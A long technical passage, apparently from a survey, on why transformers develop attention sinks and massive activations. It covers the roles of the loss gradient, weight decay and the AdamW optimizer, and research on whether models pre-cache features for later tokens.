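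They also added Qiu and colleagues' gate to Qwen3-4B during fine-tuning. The average score over five tasks fell from 73.2 to 69.8, whereas a gate present from the start of training improves a model. A network that has already learned a way to silence heads gains little from a second one and has to adjust to it.

### What a replacement can show about selection

Retraining shows that a transformer does not need attention sinks if it has another way to bring a head's output close to zero. Training may still have selected sinks in an ordinary transformer, just as it strengthened *a* in the three-weight network even though *a* was dispensable.

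Changes that fail to remove sinks from the first token are better evidence about selection than changes that succeed. Sinks largely disappear from the first token when a model has a learned key with a small value, sigmoid weights that needn't add up to one, or gates that each head can close depending on the input. They stay when the addition is a learned value, a constant gate or a gate that can't close. Some of these unsuccessful additions still improve the model, so a general improvement in training can't explain the difference. Only the first group lets a head output almost nothing depending on the context. If sinks were merely a by-product of the first token's position, it would be hard to explain why a gate applied after attention prevents them.

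Sun, Chen and colleagues tried a borderline case, a fixed extra key with both key and value set to zero, and massive activations remained. The extra key's score is always 0, so a head can put most of its attention on it only by pushing all its other scores well below zero. This may make the key too hard to use in place of the first token.

Together with the experiment on the extra key's value, the evidence favors the view that sinks are adaptive for silencing heads under softmax. They are useful in a transformer that has no other way to silence heads and largely redundant otherwise, which settles much of the dispute over whether they are useful.

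Which token becomes the sink has a different explanation. When Gu and colleagues put random tokens in the first two positions of every training text, the sink moved to the second position. When they fixed one token in the second or third position, the sink moved there. The first token can attend only to itself, so it is distinctive even before the model learns to use that difference. Training may have co-opted the difference and then strengthened it. In the 60-million-parameter model, sinks appear between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so ablating the first token's contribution at closely spaced checkpoints in that window could test this.

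The case that training selected massive activations for producing sinks is weaker. They disappear when a learned key replaces the sink, which fits this explanation. But in the model with loss only at distant positions, sinks fell to 8% of heads while the largest activation grew elevenfold. Something besides the need for sinks must make these activations large. Candidates include gradient pressure on the first token, weight decay and the optimizer.

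## What makes massive activations grow: loss gradient, weight decay and optimizer

The loss gradient, weight decay and the optimizer act on the same weights at every training step, so a researcher who records each step can measure how much each contributes to a massive activation. Most of the experiments below use AdamW, a form of the Adam optimizer that applies weight decay separately from the gradient update.

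### One update in two parts

At each step, AdamW changes a weight w by

−η × m/√v − η × λ × w

As before, η is the step size and λ is the decay coefficient. The new quantities are m, a running average of the weight's recent slopes, and v, a running average of their squares. The term with m is the loss part of the update, and the term with λ is the decay part. Over a whole run,

final weight = starting weight + sum of loss parts + sum of decay parts

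The optimizer has no term in this sum because it multiplies the slopes instead of adding to them. Suppose a steady weight has a slope of 0.0001 at every step, while a noisy weight's slope alternates between 0.01 and −0.01. The ratio of m to √v is 1 for the steady weight, where both are 0.0001, and close to 0 for the noisy weight, where m is close to 0 and √v is 0.01. AdamW therefore moves the steady weight a full step each time and hardly moves the noisy one, even though the noisy one's slopes are a hundred times larger.

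The sum is exact but can mislead over a long run. Once *a* has settled at 0.995 in the two-weight network with λ = 0.01, the loss adds about 0.01 to it per unit of time and decay removes the same amount. After another 1,000 units, the loss part has risen by about 10 and the decay part has fallen by about 10, while *a* hasn't changed.

We could instead let each past contribution shrink along with the weight. After 1,000 units, the starting value then accounts for only 0.00002 of *a*, and the loss accounts for nearly all the rest. This version shows what maintains the weight now, whereas the plain sum still includes the weight's original starting value.

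### Loss Change Allocation

An early method of this kind divides up the change in the loss rather than the weight. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, define a weight's Loss Change Allocation at one step as

(slope of the loss on the whole training set) × (change in the weight)

The sum of these products over all the weights approximates the change in the loss at that step. A negative product means that the weight's movement lowered the loss. The formula treats the loss as a straight line over each step, which is badly wrong for real networks. For a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, the total was off by about 1,190%. Lan and colleagues reduced the error to 0.03% by averaging the slope over several points within each step.

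In that network, only 50.7% of the weights lowered the loss at a typical step, and a typical weight lowered it about half the time. The first and last layers raised the loss over the whole of training. When Lan and colleagues froze the last layer at its starting values, the network trained better.

Loss Change Allocation measures how much a weight's movement lowered the loss, but it does not explain the weight's value. In the two-weight run without decay, the loss falls by 0.5, of which the method credits 0.13 to *a* and 0.37 to *b*. It gives no credit to *a*'s starting value of 0.5, which involved no movement, although *b* could not have lowered the loss without it. If we freeze *a*, the method credits the entire fall to *b*.

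Lan and colleagues trained without weight decay, so decay contributes nothing to their shares. In a run with weight decay, one could split each share in two by multiplying the slope separately by the weight-decay part of the update and by the rest of the update.

### The force on a channel

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared the loss part with the decay part for massive activations. Each massive activation occupies one channel, meaning one coordinate of the residual stream. The network's blocks write to that channel through particular rows of their output matrices. If w is the vector of all those weights and g is the gradient of the loss on them, the maintaining force is

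G = −⟨w, g⟩ / ‖w‖²

where ⟨w, g⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖w‖ is the length of w. Under plain gradient descent, G is the fractional rate at which the loss lengthens w, and λ is the rate at which decay shortens it. The vector therefore grows when G exceeds λ.

If w = (3, 4), which has length 5, and g = (−0.3, −0.9), then ⟨w, g⟩ is −4.5 and G is 4.5/25 = 0.18. With a step size of 0.1 and λ = 0.1, one step changes w to (3, 4.05) and its length grows to 5.04. The same step with λ = 0.25 instead changes w to (2.955, 3.99) and its length shrinks to 4.965.

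In the 410-million-parameter Pythia, McClendon and colleagues found forces of about 0.0001 on the large channels, compared with a weight decay coefficient of 0.01. Weight decay should therefore outweigh these forces by a factor of a hundred, yet the largest channels persist to the end of training.

AdamW's rescaling explains this. For example, if a weight of 0.5 has slopes that average −0.00005 and have a typical size of 0.005, the raw force is 0.0001. AdamW divides the average slope by the typical size, which gives −0.01, and the force becomes 0.02, or twice the decay coefficient. When McClendon and colleagues rescaled the gradients this way, the forces on the large channels rose above 0.01, while those on randomly chosen channels stayed near zero. These forces are approximate because they estimated the averages from 200 short batches of Wikipedia text rather than from the original run's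 data and optimizer state.

Rescaling can also create a force where the loss provides none. Let w be (3, 4) again, with steady slopes of (0.4, −0.3). Then ⟨w, g⟩ is 0, so making w slightly longer wouldn't change the loss. But AdamW turns the slopes into (1, −1), which gives a force of 0.04, and w grows. A force above the decay coefficient therefore doesn't show that the loss favors a larger activation.

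The raw force is a better guide to which changes lower the loss. By the logic of Loss Change Allocation, lengthening w by 1% lowers the loss by about 0.01 × G × ‖w‖². If G is 0.0001 and w has a length of 10, which is close to what McClendon and colleagues measured in a smaller model, the loss falls by only 0.0001, so further growth of a large channel barely lowers the loss.

However, the researchers measured these forces at steps 16,000, 32,000 and 48,000, and the leading channels were already established by about step 4,000. The loss gradient may have favored growth much more strongly at the beginning of training.

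### Training with and without decay

McClendon and colleagues also trained their own 51-million-parameter model, in which nearly all sizeable channels grow and later decline. Starting from a checkpoint near the peak, they continued training for 8,000 steps with and without weight decay, using the same batches and optimizer state. The median channel's magnitude kept rising without weight decay. With weight decay, it fell by 11% at a constant step size and by 18% when the step size shrank on the usual schedule.

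Weight decay therefore causes the median channel to decline. The evidence is weaker for the massive activation itself, which leveled off at a constant step size instead of declining.

In further runs with weight decay coefficients (λ) from 0.05 to 0.4, stronger decay made the massive activation peak earlier and lower. Without decay, it did not peak during the period observed. The peak's height was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, so quadrupling λ roughly halved it. Decay therefore limited growth in these runs, although the paper's subtitle includes the phrase "weight-decay-driven growth".

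A simple balance gives the same square root. Suppose the rescaled push from the loss weakens as w gets longer, in proportion to 1/‖w‖. Then

d‖w‖/dt = η × (c/‖w‖ − λ‖w‖)

for some constant c, and growth stops at ‖w‖ = √(c/λ). While decay is still negligible, this equation makes the length grow in proportion to the square root of time, which McClendon and colleagues also observed.

The equation predicts a plateau, but in the run with λ = 0.1 the massive activation shrank by about a fifth. The length of w rose from 10.8 to 11.5, but the activation produced per unit of length fell from 4.2 to 3.2. So decay doesn't lower the activation by shrinking the weights that write it. The researchers could not establish why the activation per unit of length fell.

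Weight decay also limits massive activations in larger models. In the 7-billion-parameter models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the largest activation was 12,275 without decay and 3,818 with a decay coefficient of 0.1. The model without decay had fewer sink heads (33.8% against 46.0%) and slightly worse perplexity, so its larger activations brought no obvious benefit.

The optimizer's settings also affect the size of massive activations. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues made Adam average the squared gradients over a much longer period, the largest activation fell to 1,855. That model also had worse perplexity, so slower learning may account for part of the drop.

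### Gradient sinks

A large gradient on the first token may help to explain why its activations grow. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, point out that attention carries gradients backwards along the same routes as it carries information forwards. If a later token t gives the first token an attention weight of a_t, the gradient on the first token's value vector is

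Σ a_t g_t, summed over all tokens t that attend to it

where g_t is the gradient on the head's output at t. If 2,000 tokens each give the first token a weight of 0.5, and their gradients point the same way, the first token receives 1,000 times the gradient of a single output. Chen and colleagues call this concentration a gradient sink. In the models they examined, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens.

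Large activations weaken this gradient before it reaches earlier layers, because the backward pass through normalization divides it by the root mean square of the token's activations. A token with activations a thousand times larger than usual passes back roughly a thousandth of the gradient. Chen and colleagues therefore describe massive activations as "adaptive regulators" of the gradient.

They tested this idea with V-scale, which changes each value vector v to

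v × ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C)

Each head learns its own C. Sink tokens have short value vectors, so V-scale affects them most. If ‖v‖² is a ninth of C, V-scale shortens v to a tenth of its length. It also reduces the gradient to 28% along v and to 10% perpendicular to v. V-scale leaves long value vectors and their gradients almost unchanged.

With V-scale, the first token's gradient in a 0.3-billion-parameter model fell from about 40 times the early-token average to 5.6 times. Massive activations shrank considerably, but attention sinks remained. In a pair of 1-billion-parameter models, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 22.83 with V-scale and 22.84 without it.

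V-scale also shortens the values in the forward pass, which could itself have shrunk the massive activations. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a control that changes only the gradients. Massive activations shrank in this model too. For any weights, the control computes the same outputs and loss as an ordinary transformer, so the shrinkage must come from how training changes the weights.

### What "adaptive" means here

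Chen and colleagues call massive activations adaptive, meaning that the activations respond to gradient pressure and reduce it. This describes an effect on training rather than selection by the objective. The objective could select massive activations for damping gradients only if damping lowered the loss. The loss has no term for gradient size, and a smaller gradient changes the next update without changing the current predictions.

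Doubling all of a token's activations also leaves its normalized activations the same. A block that reads the token therefore receives the same input, so the extra size reduces the loss little or not at all.

Gradient pressure could still make activations grow without any selection for damping. If normalization makes the loss independent of a vector's length, the gradient is perpendicular to the vector, so a gradient step always makes the vector longer. For example, a perpendicular step of length 1 lengthens a vector of length 5 to √26, or about 5.1. Under plain gradient descent, large gradients would therefore lengthen the vector until its length damped them. The damping would then be a by-product of how training updates weights. AdamW's steps depend much less on the size of the gradient, so this feedback might be weaker in language models.

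Selection could also explain the V-scale results. The gradient that V-scale weakens is part of the loss's influence on the first token. It may push that token towards a short, constant value vector, which helps heads output very little, and a massive activation is one way to produce such a vector. Weakening the gradient would then shrink massive activations even if damping played no part.

An experimenter could test this by removing only the damping. The forward pass would stay the same, but the backward pass would multiply the first token's gradient by the root mean square, undoing the division by normalization. If massive activations still formed, damping could not explain them. If they didn't, the experimenter would have to check that the larger gradients hadn't destabilized training.

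Damping also depends more on the token's overall size than on any single activation. McClendon and colleagues deleted the largest channels one at a time in their 51-million-parameter model. Deleting the massive activation changed the token's root mean square by only about 5%, and the gradient stayed roughly inversely proportional to the root mean square whichever channel they deleted.

### Why the large values occupy a few coordinates

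A transformer's design gives little reason for large values to concentrate in particular coordinates. Its blocks read and write the residual stream through full matrices, so rotating the stream and adjusting the matrices to match would give essentially the same outputs. In a stream with 4,096 coordinates, a vector of length 2,560 pointing in a random direction has values of around 40, which are too small to count as massive.

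Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause of the outliers in a model with 200 million parameters. They first removed the scale factor that normalization learns for each coordinate, and the outliers remained. To test whether rounding errors were the cause, they placed a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the blocks. The model trained equally well, but the outliers now lined up with the blocks' coordinates instead of the stream's.

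Adam was the remaining suspected cause, because it rescales each weight separately and so treats coordinates differently from other directions. Elhage and colleagues considered this conclusion provisional because they had not trained with another optimizer.

Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, made that comparison in a small model. They measured excess kurtosis, which is 0 for values that follow a bell curve and large when a few values are far larger in magnitude than the rest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) needed about 16 times as many steps as Adam to reach the same loss, but it produced no outliers.

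Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, used Muon, a faster alternative optimizer that updates a weight matrix as a whole, with steps of about equal size in all its directions. They also tried two changes to the architecture, replacing normalization's separate scale factors with a single factor and adding a learned matrix that spreads large embedding values over many coordinates.

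| Model | Training | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million parameters | Adam | Over 100 |
| 12 million parameters | SGD with momentum | About 0 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | Adam | 1,819 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | Muon for the embeddings too | 361 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | Muon, with Adam for the embeddings and both architecture changes | 0.04 |

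The larger models were trained on 100 billion tokens. The last of them averaged 41.4 on ten benchmarks, compared with 41.5 for the one trained with Adam. The same recipe also avoided outliers in a run of a trillion tokens, although attention sinks remained.

In the larger model, Adam is not the only source of the outliers. Replacing Adam with Muon for most weights hardly helped while the embeddings still used Adam and normalization still had a separate factor for each coordinate. Adding either architecture change to Muon lowered the kurtosis substantially, but only both together removed the outliers. If several parts of training can each single out coordinates, removing one may have little effect, as Elhage and colleagues found when they changed only normalization. *Understanding and Minimising* (2024) also reports that removing the standard normalization layers reduces outliers without slowing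 convergence.

These experiments explain the concentration of large values better than their total size. Excess kurtosis stays the same if every activation doubles, and rotating a massive vector can bring its kurtosis close to zero. The first token can therefore still be very large overall when kurtosis is low. Elhage and colleagues also counted any value above 6 on any token as an outlier, so their outliers were much more common than massive activations.

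### Why particular channels win

Changing the seed changes which channels become massive. In McClendon and colleagues' 51-million-parameter model, the largest channel was number 207 with one seed and number 263 with another. Across three seeds of the 410-million-parameter Pythia, the sets of three largest channels did not overlap.

Within a run, the channels that end up largest take the lead early and then widen it. In the default Pythia run, the final top three had held the first three places since about step 4,000. Their share of the first token's squared length rose from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at the end, as most of the other large channels shrank. The top three gained about 2.9 times as much as the other channels lost, so those losses can't account for all of their growth.

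The maintaining force doesn't explain which large channels survive. After rescaling, the forces on surviving channels overlapped with those on channels that later collapsed. On text outside the training data, the force on a surviving channel could be negative. McClendon and colleagues also found no sign that the number of surviving channels depends on how much attention the sink receives.

The channels start out interchangeable, so which ones develop massive activations probably depends on the starting weights and the order of the data. The available seeds don't show how much each contributes. An experimenter could keep the starting weights and reshuffle the data, then keep the data order and change the starting weights. If the same channels developed massive activations after reshuffling, their advantage would already be present at initialization. If different channels did, runs forked at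 closely spaced checkpoints before step 4,000 could show when the outcome becomes fixed.

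## Features the next token does not need: splitting the gradient by its source

Researchers can divide a weight's updates more finely than between loss and decay. A language model's loss is a sum with one term for each position in the text, so they can also trace which position's prediction a gradient came from and by what route it reached the weights. This helps explain why models trained only to predict the next token also represent facts that don't help predict that token.

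Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, gave language models the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in a word such as "fright" and a line break. The next token is only the first word of the second line, but in the largest models they tested from three families, a probe at the line break could predict the rhyming word, which the model writes about eight tokens later. They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a prompt that called for a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of completions switched to the other rhyme. Almost none did in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, so these two models represent the rhyme at the line break without noticeably relying on it there.

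Information about a later word can also help a model predict the next one. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, had Qwen-3 models complete "Someone who handles financial records is". The 14-billion-parameter model has features for "accountant" that are active before it writes "a" or "an", and setting such features to zero made "an" less likely. So knowing what a feature represents isn't enough to tell whether the model needs it to predict the next token.

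### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) proposed two explanations for why a model computes information that later positions use. Under *pre-caching*, the model computes a feature at one position because later positions benefit from it, so the feature is adaptive for its later use. Under *breadcrumbs*, the features that best serve the current prediction happen to serve later ones too, so they are adaptive for the current prediction and co-opted by later positions.

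"Later" here means later in the text, not later in training. The losses at all positions of a text contribute to the same training step. If L_j is the loss at position j, then

slope of the total loss = Σ (slope of L_j through the weights as used at position i), over all i and all j ≥ i

The terms with j = i reward features for helping the current prediction. Only the terms with j > i, which reward features for helping later predictions, can produce pre-caching. Wu and colleagues' *myopic training* removes these terms. Later positions can still attend to earlier ones, but no gradient flows back from their losses into the earlier activations.

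The first test used a task that requires preparation. The input is a series of random numbers. The right answer at each position is either the current number or, with probability p, the sum of sin(10x) over the ten numbers before it. A small network does best by computing sin(10x) for each number at its own position, where the result is useless, and adding up the results later. Ordinary two-layer transformers learned to do this. A model that always answers zero has a loss, divided by p, of 1.26. On the same measure, the ordinary transformers scored between 0.003 and 0.096, and myopic ones scored between 0.97 and 1.26.

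Ordinary text gave a very different result. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models on passages of 64 tokens:

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Current prediction only, with earlier activations supplied by the frozen ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No information from earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopic model gets 94% of the benefit that the ordinary model gets from earlier tokens (1.93 out of 2.05), so breadcrumbs are nearly enough at this size. Wu and colleagues point out that the ordinary model may still pre-cache, since this result shows only that a model can do almost as well without it. The third row shows that ignoring later positions would improve the ordinary model's current predictions by only 0.02, so it gives up little to prepare for them.

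The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. However, these runs started from the public, ordinarily trained checkpoints, which already contained whatever pre-cached features the models had learned. The runs are therefore a better test of whether the models keep such features than of where the features came from.

In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) divide the gradient in the same way and separate predicting the next token from carrying information for distant later positions. Their transformer processes an extra token after each real one. The extra token makes the prediction, and distant later positions can read only the real token. At 1.7 billion parameters, this lowered the loss from 2.458 to 2.390. A control with the extra tokens but without the separation reached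 2.410, so most of the improvement came from extra computation. The remaining 0.020 is a better estimate of how much doing both jobs in one place raises the loss. It is about as small as the corresponding figure for GPT-2, although the two experiments measure different things.

### Three components of one gradient

Myopic training changes the whole network at once. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) developed a method for studying individual features in an ordinary training run. Their method also covers the effect of sharing weights across positions, which the choice between pre-caching and breadcrumbs leaves out. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a gradient that improves a computation at one position also changes that computation at the others.

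The method starts with one activation vector h_i, the residual stream at position i after a chosen layer. A *stop-gradient* at h_i leaves the network's outputs unchanged but treats h_i as a constant when computing slopes, which blocks every route through it. If ∇L_j is the ordinary gradient of the loss at position j, and ∇L_j^stop is the gradient with the stop in place, the three components are

direct = ∇L_i − ∇L_i^stop
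pre-cached = Σ (∇L_j − ∇L_j^stop), over all j ≠ i
shared = Σ ∇L_j^stop, over all j

The direct component is the part of the gradient that comes from the current prediction and passes through h_i to the weights. The pre-cached component also passes through h_i but comes from later predictions. Predictions at earlier positions don't depend on h_i, so their terms are zero. The shared component is the rest of the gradient, which doesn't pass through h_i.

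The components add up to the whole gradient. Each stopped gradient is added once in the shared component and subtracted once in one of the other two, so the stopped gradients cancel and leave the sum of all the ∇L_j.

A sequence of three tokens shows how this works. Let a single weight *a*, starting at 0, compute the same feature at every position, so that h_1 = h_2 = h_3 = a. The first prediction doesn't use the feature. The second should equal 1 and is the average of h_1 and h_2. The third should also equal 1 and is simply h_3. The losses that depend on *a* are

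L_2 = ½(1 − (h_1 + h_2)/2)²
L_3 = ½(1 − h_3)²

Each has a slope of −1 with respect to *a* at the start, for a total of −2. Suppose we study position 1. The first prediction contributes nothing, so the direct component is 0. With a stop-gradient at h_1, the slope of L_2 changes from −1 to −0.5, so the pre-cached component is −0.5. The shared component is what remains with the stop in place, −0.5 from L_2 and −1 from L_3. The other positions give different divisions of the same gradient:

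| Position studied | Direct | Pre-cached | Shared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −2 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Three quarters of the push towards the feature at position 1 comes from its usefulness at positions 2 and 3. If the second prediction ignored h_1, all of the push would come from those two positions, and the network would compute the feature at position 1 only as a by-product of using the same weights where the feature is useful. Rofin and colleagues call this *circuit sharing*.

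### From gradients to a feature

A gradient component changes thousands or millions of weights, and the researchers need to know how much those changes contribute to one feature. They represent the feature by a direction w, which they get by training a linear probe on the finished network. If θ is the network's current weights and θ* its final ones, the *feature mismatch* on an input is

R = ½ (w·h_i(θ) − w·h_i(θ*))²

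This is half the squared difference between the feature's current value and its final value. The *influence* of a gradient component G is

influence = ∇R · G

where ∇R is the slope of the mismatch with respect to the weights. Gradient descent moves the weights against G, so a positive influence means that the component brings the feature closer to its final value. Adding up the influences over every step gives the component's *integrated influence*.

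In the three-token example, *a* ends at 1, so the mismatch at position 1 starts at 0.5. Under gradient flow, the integrated influences are 0 for the direct component, 0.125 for the pre-cached one and 0.375 for the shared one, which add up to the full initial mismatch.

Adam rescales the gradient, so its update isn't a simple sum over the components. Rofin and colleagues keep a separate running average of each component's gradient and divide all three by the same √v, computed from the whole gradient. The three parts then add up exactly to Adam's step. The components still affect one another, since a large shared gradient raises v, which shrinks the pre-cached part of the step. The printed formula for these parts includes the step's minus sign, which would reverse the sign of the influence, but the researchers interpret positive values as support for the feature.

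The researchers train the network, fit the probes, and then repeat the training run with the same starting weights and data order, computing the influences at every batch. They can't compute the influences during the first run because neither w nor θ* exists until training ends.

### Majority tasks

Rofin and colleagues first compared four kinds of training on two artificial tasks, using two-layer transformers and ten seeds. Training was either ordinary or myopic, and the weights were either the same at every position or *untied*, with one set for the first ten positions and another for the rest. Untying the weights prevents the two halves from sharing circuits.

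In both tasks, the first ten tokens are random. In Majority, the next ten repeat the most frequent token so far. In Conditioned Majority, they repeat the token that most often followed the token A. The study tests whether the network represents "the most frequent token so far" in Majority and "the previous token is A" in Conditioned Majority. Neither feature helps predict the next token while the tokens are random.

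In the first half, probes read both features least reliably when training was both myopic and untied. Allowing either pre-caching or circuit sharing improved the probes' performance. The theory predicts this, because myopic and untied training removes every reward for computing these features there.

The Conditioned Majority task itself also requires pre-caching. Accuracy on the first non-random token was 0.99 with ordinary training and 1.00 with untied training, but 0.76 with either kind of myopic training. The solution resembles an induction circuit, whose first step is to record the previous token. Only gradients from later positions reinforce that step, and myopic training removes them. The myopic network with one set of weights solved plain Majority perfectly, so attention can still work under myopic training.

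The attribution results were less consistent. In Majority, the shared component dominated until the tenth token, where the feature starts to help with the next prediction. In Conditioned Majority, the pre-cached component dominated when training was untied. Ordinary training showed no clear pattern, even though myopic training had shown that the task needs pre-caching. Rofin and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network learned a less robust shortcut instead of the expected circuit.

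### Unneeded squares in Othello

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares and capture each other's discs by trapping them in a line. Researchers have trained transformers on lists of moves and found that probes can read the board from the models' activations. But *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned to output the board often recovers only enough of it to work out the legal moves.

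Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on about 5 million random games. They call an occupied square useful if flipping its disc would change which moves are legal next. Probes decoded useful squares better than other occupied squares at every layer, and the gap grew with depth. The table gives 95% intervals for the integrated influences.

| Component | Squares needed for the next move | Squares not needed |
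|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three together | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For unneeded squares, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, but the pre-cached and shared influences are positive. This explains the earlier finding that the model represents these squares, but less well than needed ones. Representing them doesn't help the current prediction, but it helps later ones, and the same weights are useful elsewhere. Judging by the midpoint of each interval, the shared influence is about three and a half times as large as the pre-cached one, so the representation of an unneeded square looks largely like a by-product.

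The evidence comes from a single training run, so the intervals can't reflect how much another seed would change the result. The researchers studied 16 central squares at every fourth move, and influences at individual positions were noisy.

The shared component can include preparation for later positions as well as by-products. Suppose layer 1 computes a feature at position 5, and a layer 2 head at position 9 reads it. If we study position 5 after layer 4, the gradient from position 9 doesn't pass through the activation we chose, so the method counts it as shared. Yet this gradient trains the network to prepare something at position 5 for later use. The deeper the chosen layer, the more of this preparation the shared component can include.

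The shared component misses some by-products. Weights are shared between games as well as between positions, and each Adam step pools many games. If a square matters after move 20 in one game but not in another, the first game's direct gradient can improve the representation in both. The method counts this improvement as direct influence. Direct influence on unneeded squares was close to zero on average, so the Othello results show no clear effect of this kind.

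### Syntax and position in children's stories

The researchers then trained four-layer language models, using ten random seeds, on short stories written in simple English. The average loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, which correspond to typical probabilities of 8.0% and 3.7% for the correct next token.

This gap of 0.76 is far larger than the 0.12 that Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2, but the two experiments may block different gradients. Wu and colleagues stop gradients at the earlier activations, so the matrices that turn these activations into keys and values still learn from later losses. Rofin and colleagues describe stopping gradients after the keys and values, which would prevent those matrices from learning from later losses. The models, texts and length of training differ too.

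Although the myopic models had higher loss, probes could decode parts of speech and grammatical roles from them about as well as from ordinary models. In the ordinary models, the direct influence on these features was larger than the pre-cached influence at every layer. Rofin and colleagues conclude that simple syntax doesn't need pre-caching. But a word's part of speech often depends mostly on the word itself, so a probe might decode much of it from an untrained network. The influence results are better evidence because they measure what changed the feature during training.

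One feature, how far into the original story a token came, behaved differently from the others. The researchers probed for it in models given 64-token passages cut from longer stories. In the second and third layers, the pre-cached influence on this feature was larger than the direct influence. The pre-cached influence appeared partway through training, which suggests that later positions had begun to use the feature by then.

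### Gemma 2 near its final weights

Repeating the training run of a large model is too expensive, so Rofin and colleagues used a substitute for Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters. They took features from a sparse autoencoder, deleted each one where it was most active, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The measure of change was the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. They then computed

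Q = (total change in the predictions after the next one) / (change in the next prediction)

A high Q means the feature matters mainly for later tokens. Under simplifying assumptions, Q approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence, but only close to the final weights. Q is a form of endpoint ablation that separates early effects from late ones, and it has no term for the shared component.

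Q ranged from 0.002 to about 13,700 across 14,565 features. Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were more common at both extremes. A feature for the article "An" had one of the lowest values, and a feature for class and method definitions in programs had the highest. Rofin and colleagues suggest that formal tasks such as parsing code need more pre-caching.

Predictable text could produce the same pattern at the high end. The next token in a program is often almost certain, so deleting a feature hardly changes that prediction. The denominator of Q is then tiny, and Q can be very large even if the effect on later tokens is modest. Comparing the total effect on later tokens instead of Q, at positions where the next token is equally predictable, would test this.

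The researchers also trained linear maps to predict tokens further ahead from Gemma's activations. If those predictions relied mainly on pre-cached features, the maps should rely more on features with high Q, but the correlation was negative. The researchers take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs, since information about future tokens seems to come more from features that also help predict the next one. The test only measures what a linear map can read from the activations, which, as with the rhymes at the line break, may differ from what the model uses.

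### What the division leaves open

Integrated influence comes closer than the other tests to measuring selection *for* an effect, because it follows the gradients that shaped the weights. But it identifies only the route a gradient took, not the effect that was selected for. A pre-cached influence on a board square shows that the loss on some later prediction reinforced the square's representation. That prediction could have been the next legal move or one thirty moves later, or the representation might have helped to build another feature. Removing the loss on copied text isolates one effect, and the two approaches could be combined by splitting the later losses by kind of prediction.

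The method also measures progress toward the final feature, so an early version of the feature that used another direction wouldn't count, and a contribution that later training reversed would cancel out. The final feature's direction comes from a probe, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) warns that probes can pick up spurious correlations.

The mismatch can shrink even if the network doesn't learn the fact in question. Suppose the final feature has a value of 3 when a square holds the player's own disc and 1 when it holds the opponent's, and both values start at 0. The average mismatch is 2.5. If training moves both values to 2, the mismatch falls to 0.5, but the feature still has the same value for both discs. Some of the shared influence in Othello could be like this.

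Finally, the influences are calculated as if the mismatch changed linearly within each training step. Lan and colleagues used a similar approximation for the loss, and it was badly wrong until they averaged over several points within each step. The total influence in the Othello table can't be used to check the approximation, because it is the sum of the three components. Comparing that total with the measured fall in mismatch over the same run would show how large the error is.

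### Attribution and retraining can disagree

In the three-token example, the pre-cached component accounts for a quarter of the feature at position 1 and the shared component for the rest. If we block the pre-cached gradient and train again, *a* still reaches 1. If we instead give position 1 a separate weight, which removes the shared component, that weight also reaches 1 because the gradient from L_2 still increases it. The weight at position 1 stays at 0 only when we remove both components. Neither source was therefore necessary, although the shares correctly describe the ordinary run.

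The Othello results disagree in the opposite direction. The pre-cached influence was small for unneeded squares and indistinguishable from zero for needed ones. But when Rofin and colleagues retrained the model myopically, training was less stable, the model never matched the ordinary model's performance, and probes recovered the board from it much less accurately.

Part of the reason is that the pre-cached component covers gradients from later losses that pass through one chosen activation, while myopic training blocks gradients from later losses at every position and in every layer. For example, when we study position 1, a gradient from the third prediction through h_2 counts as shared, but myopic training removes it too.

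Early contributions can also make later ones possible, as the starting value of *a* did in the two-weight network. A small pre-cached gradient might start a circuit that the direct and shared gradients then strengthen. Attribution would count only the pre-cached gradient's own small contribution, even though retraining without that gradient would also remove the later contributions that depended on it.

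A more selective intervention would make the comparison fairer. Chen and colleagues traced induction heads to particular training passages, then checked their estimates by changing those passages and retraining. An experimenter could similarly retrain the model while blocking gradients from later losses only along one feature's direction, at the positions where the next token doesn't need that feature. If the feature still formed there, the shared component would be enough to produce it. If it didn't, the small pre-cached influence would have mattered far more than its size suggests.
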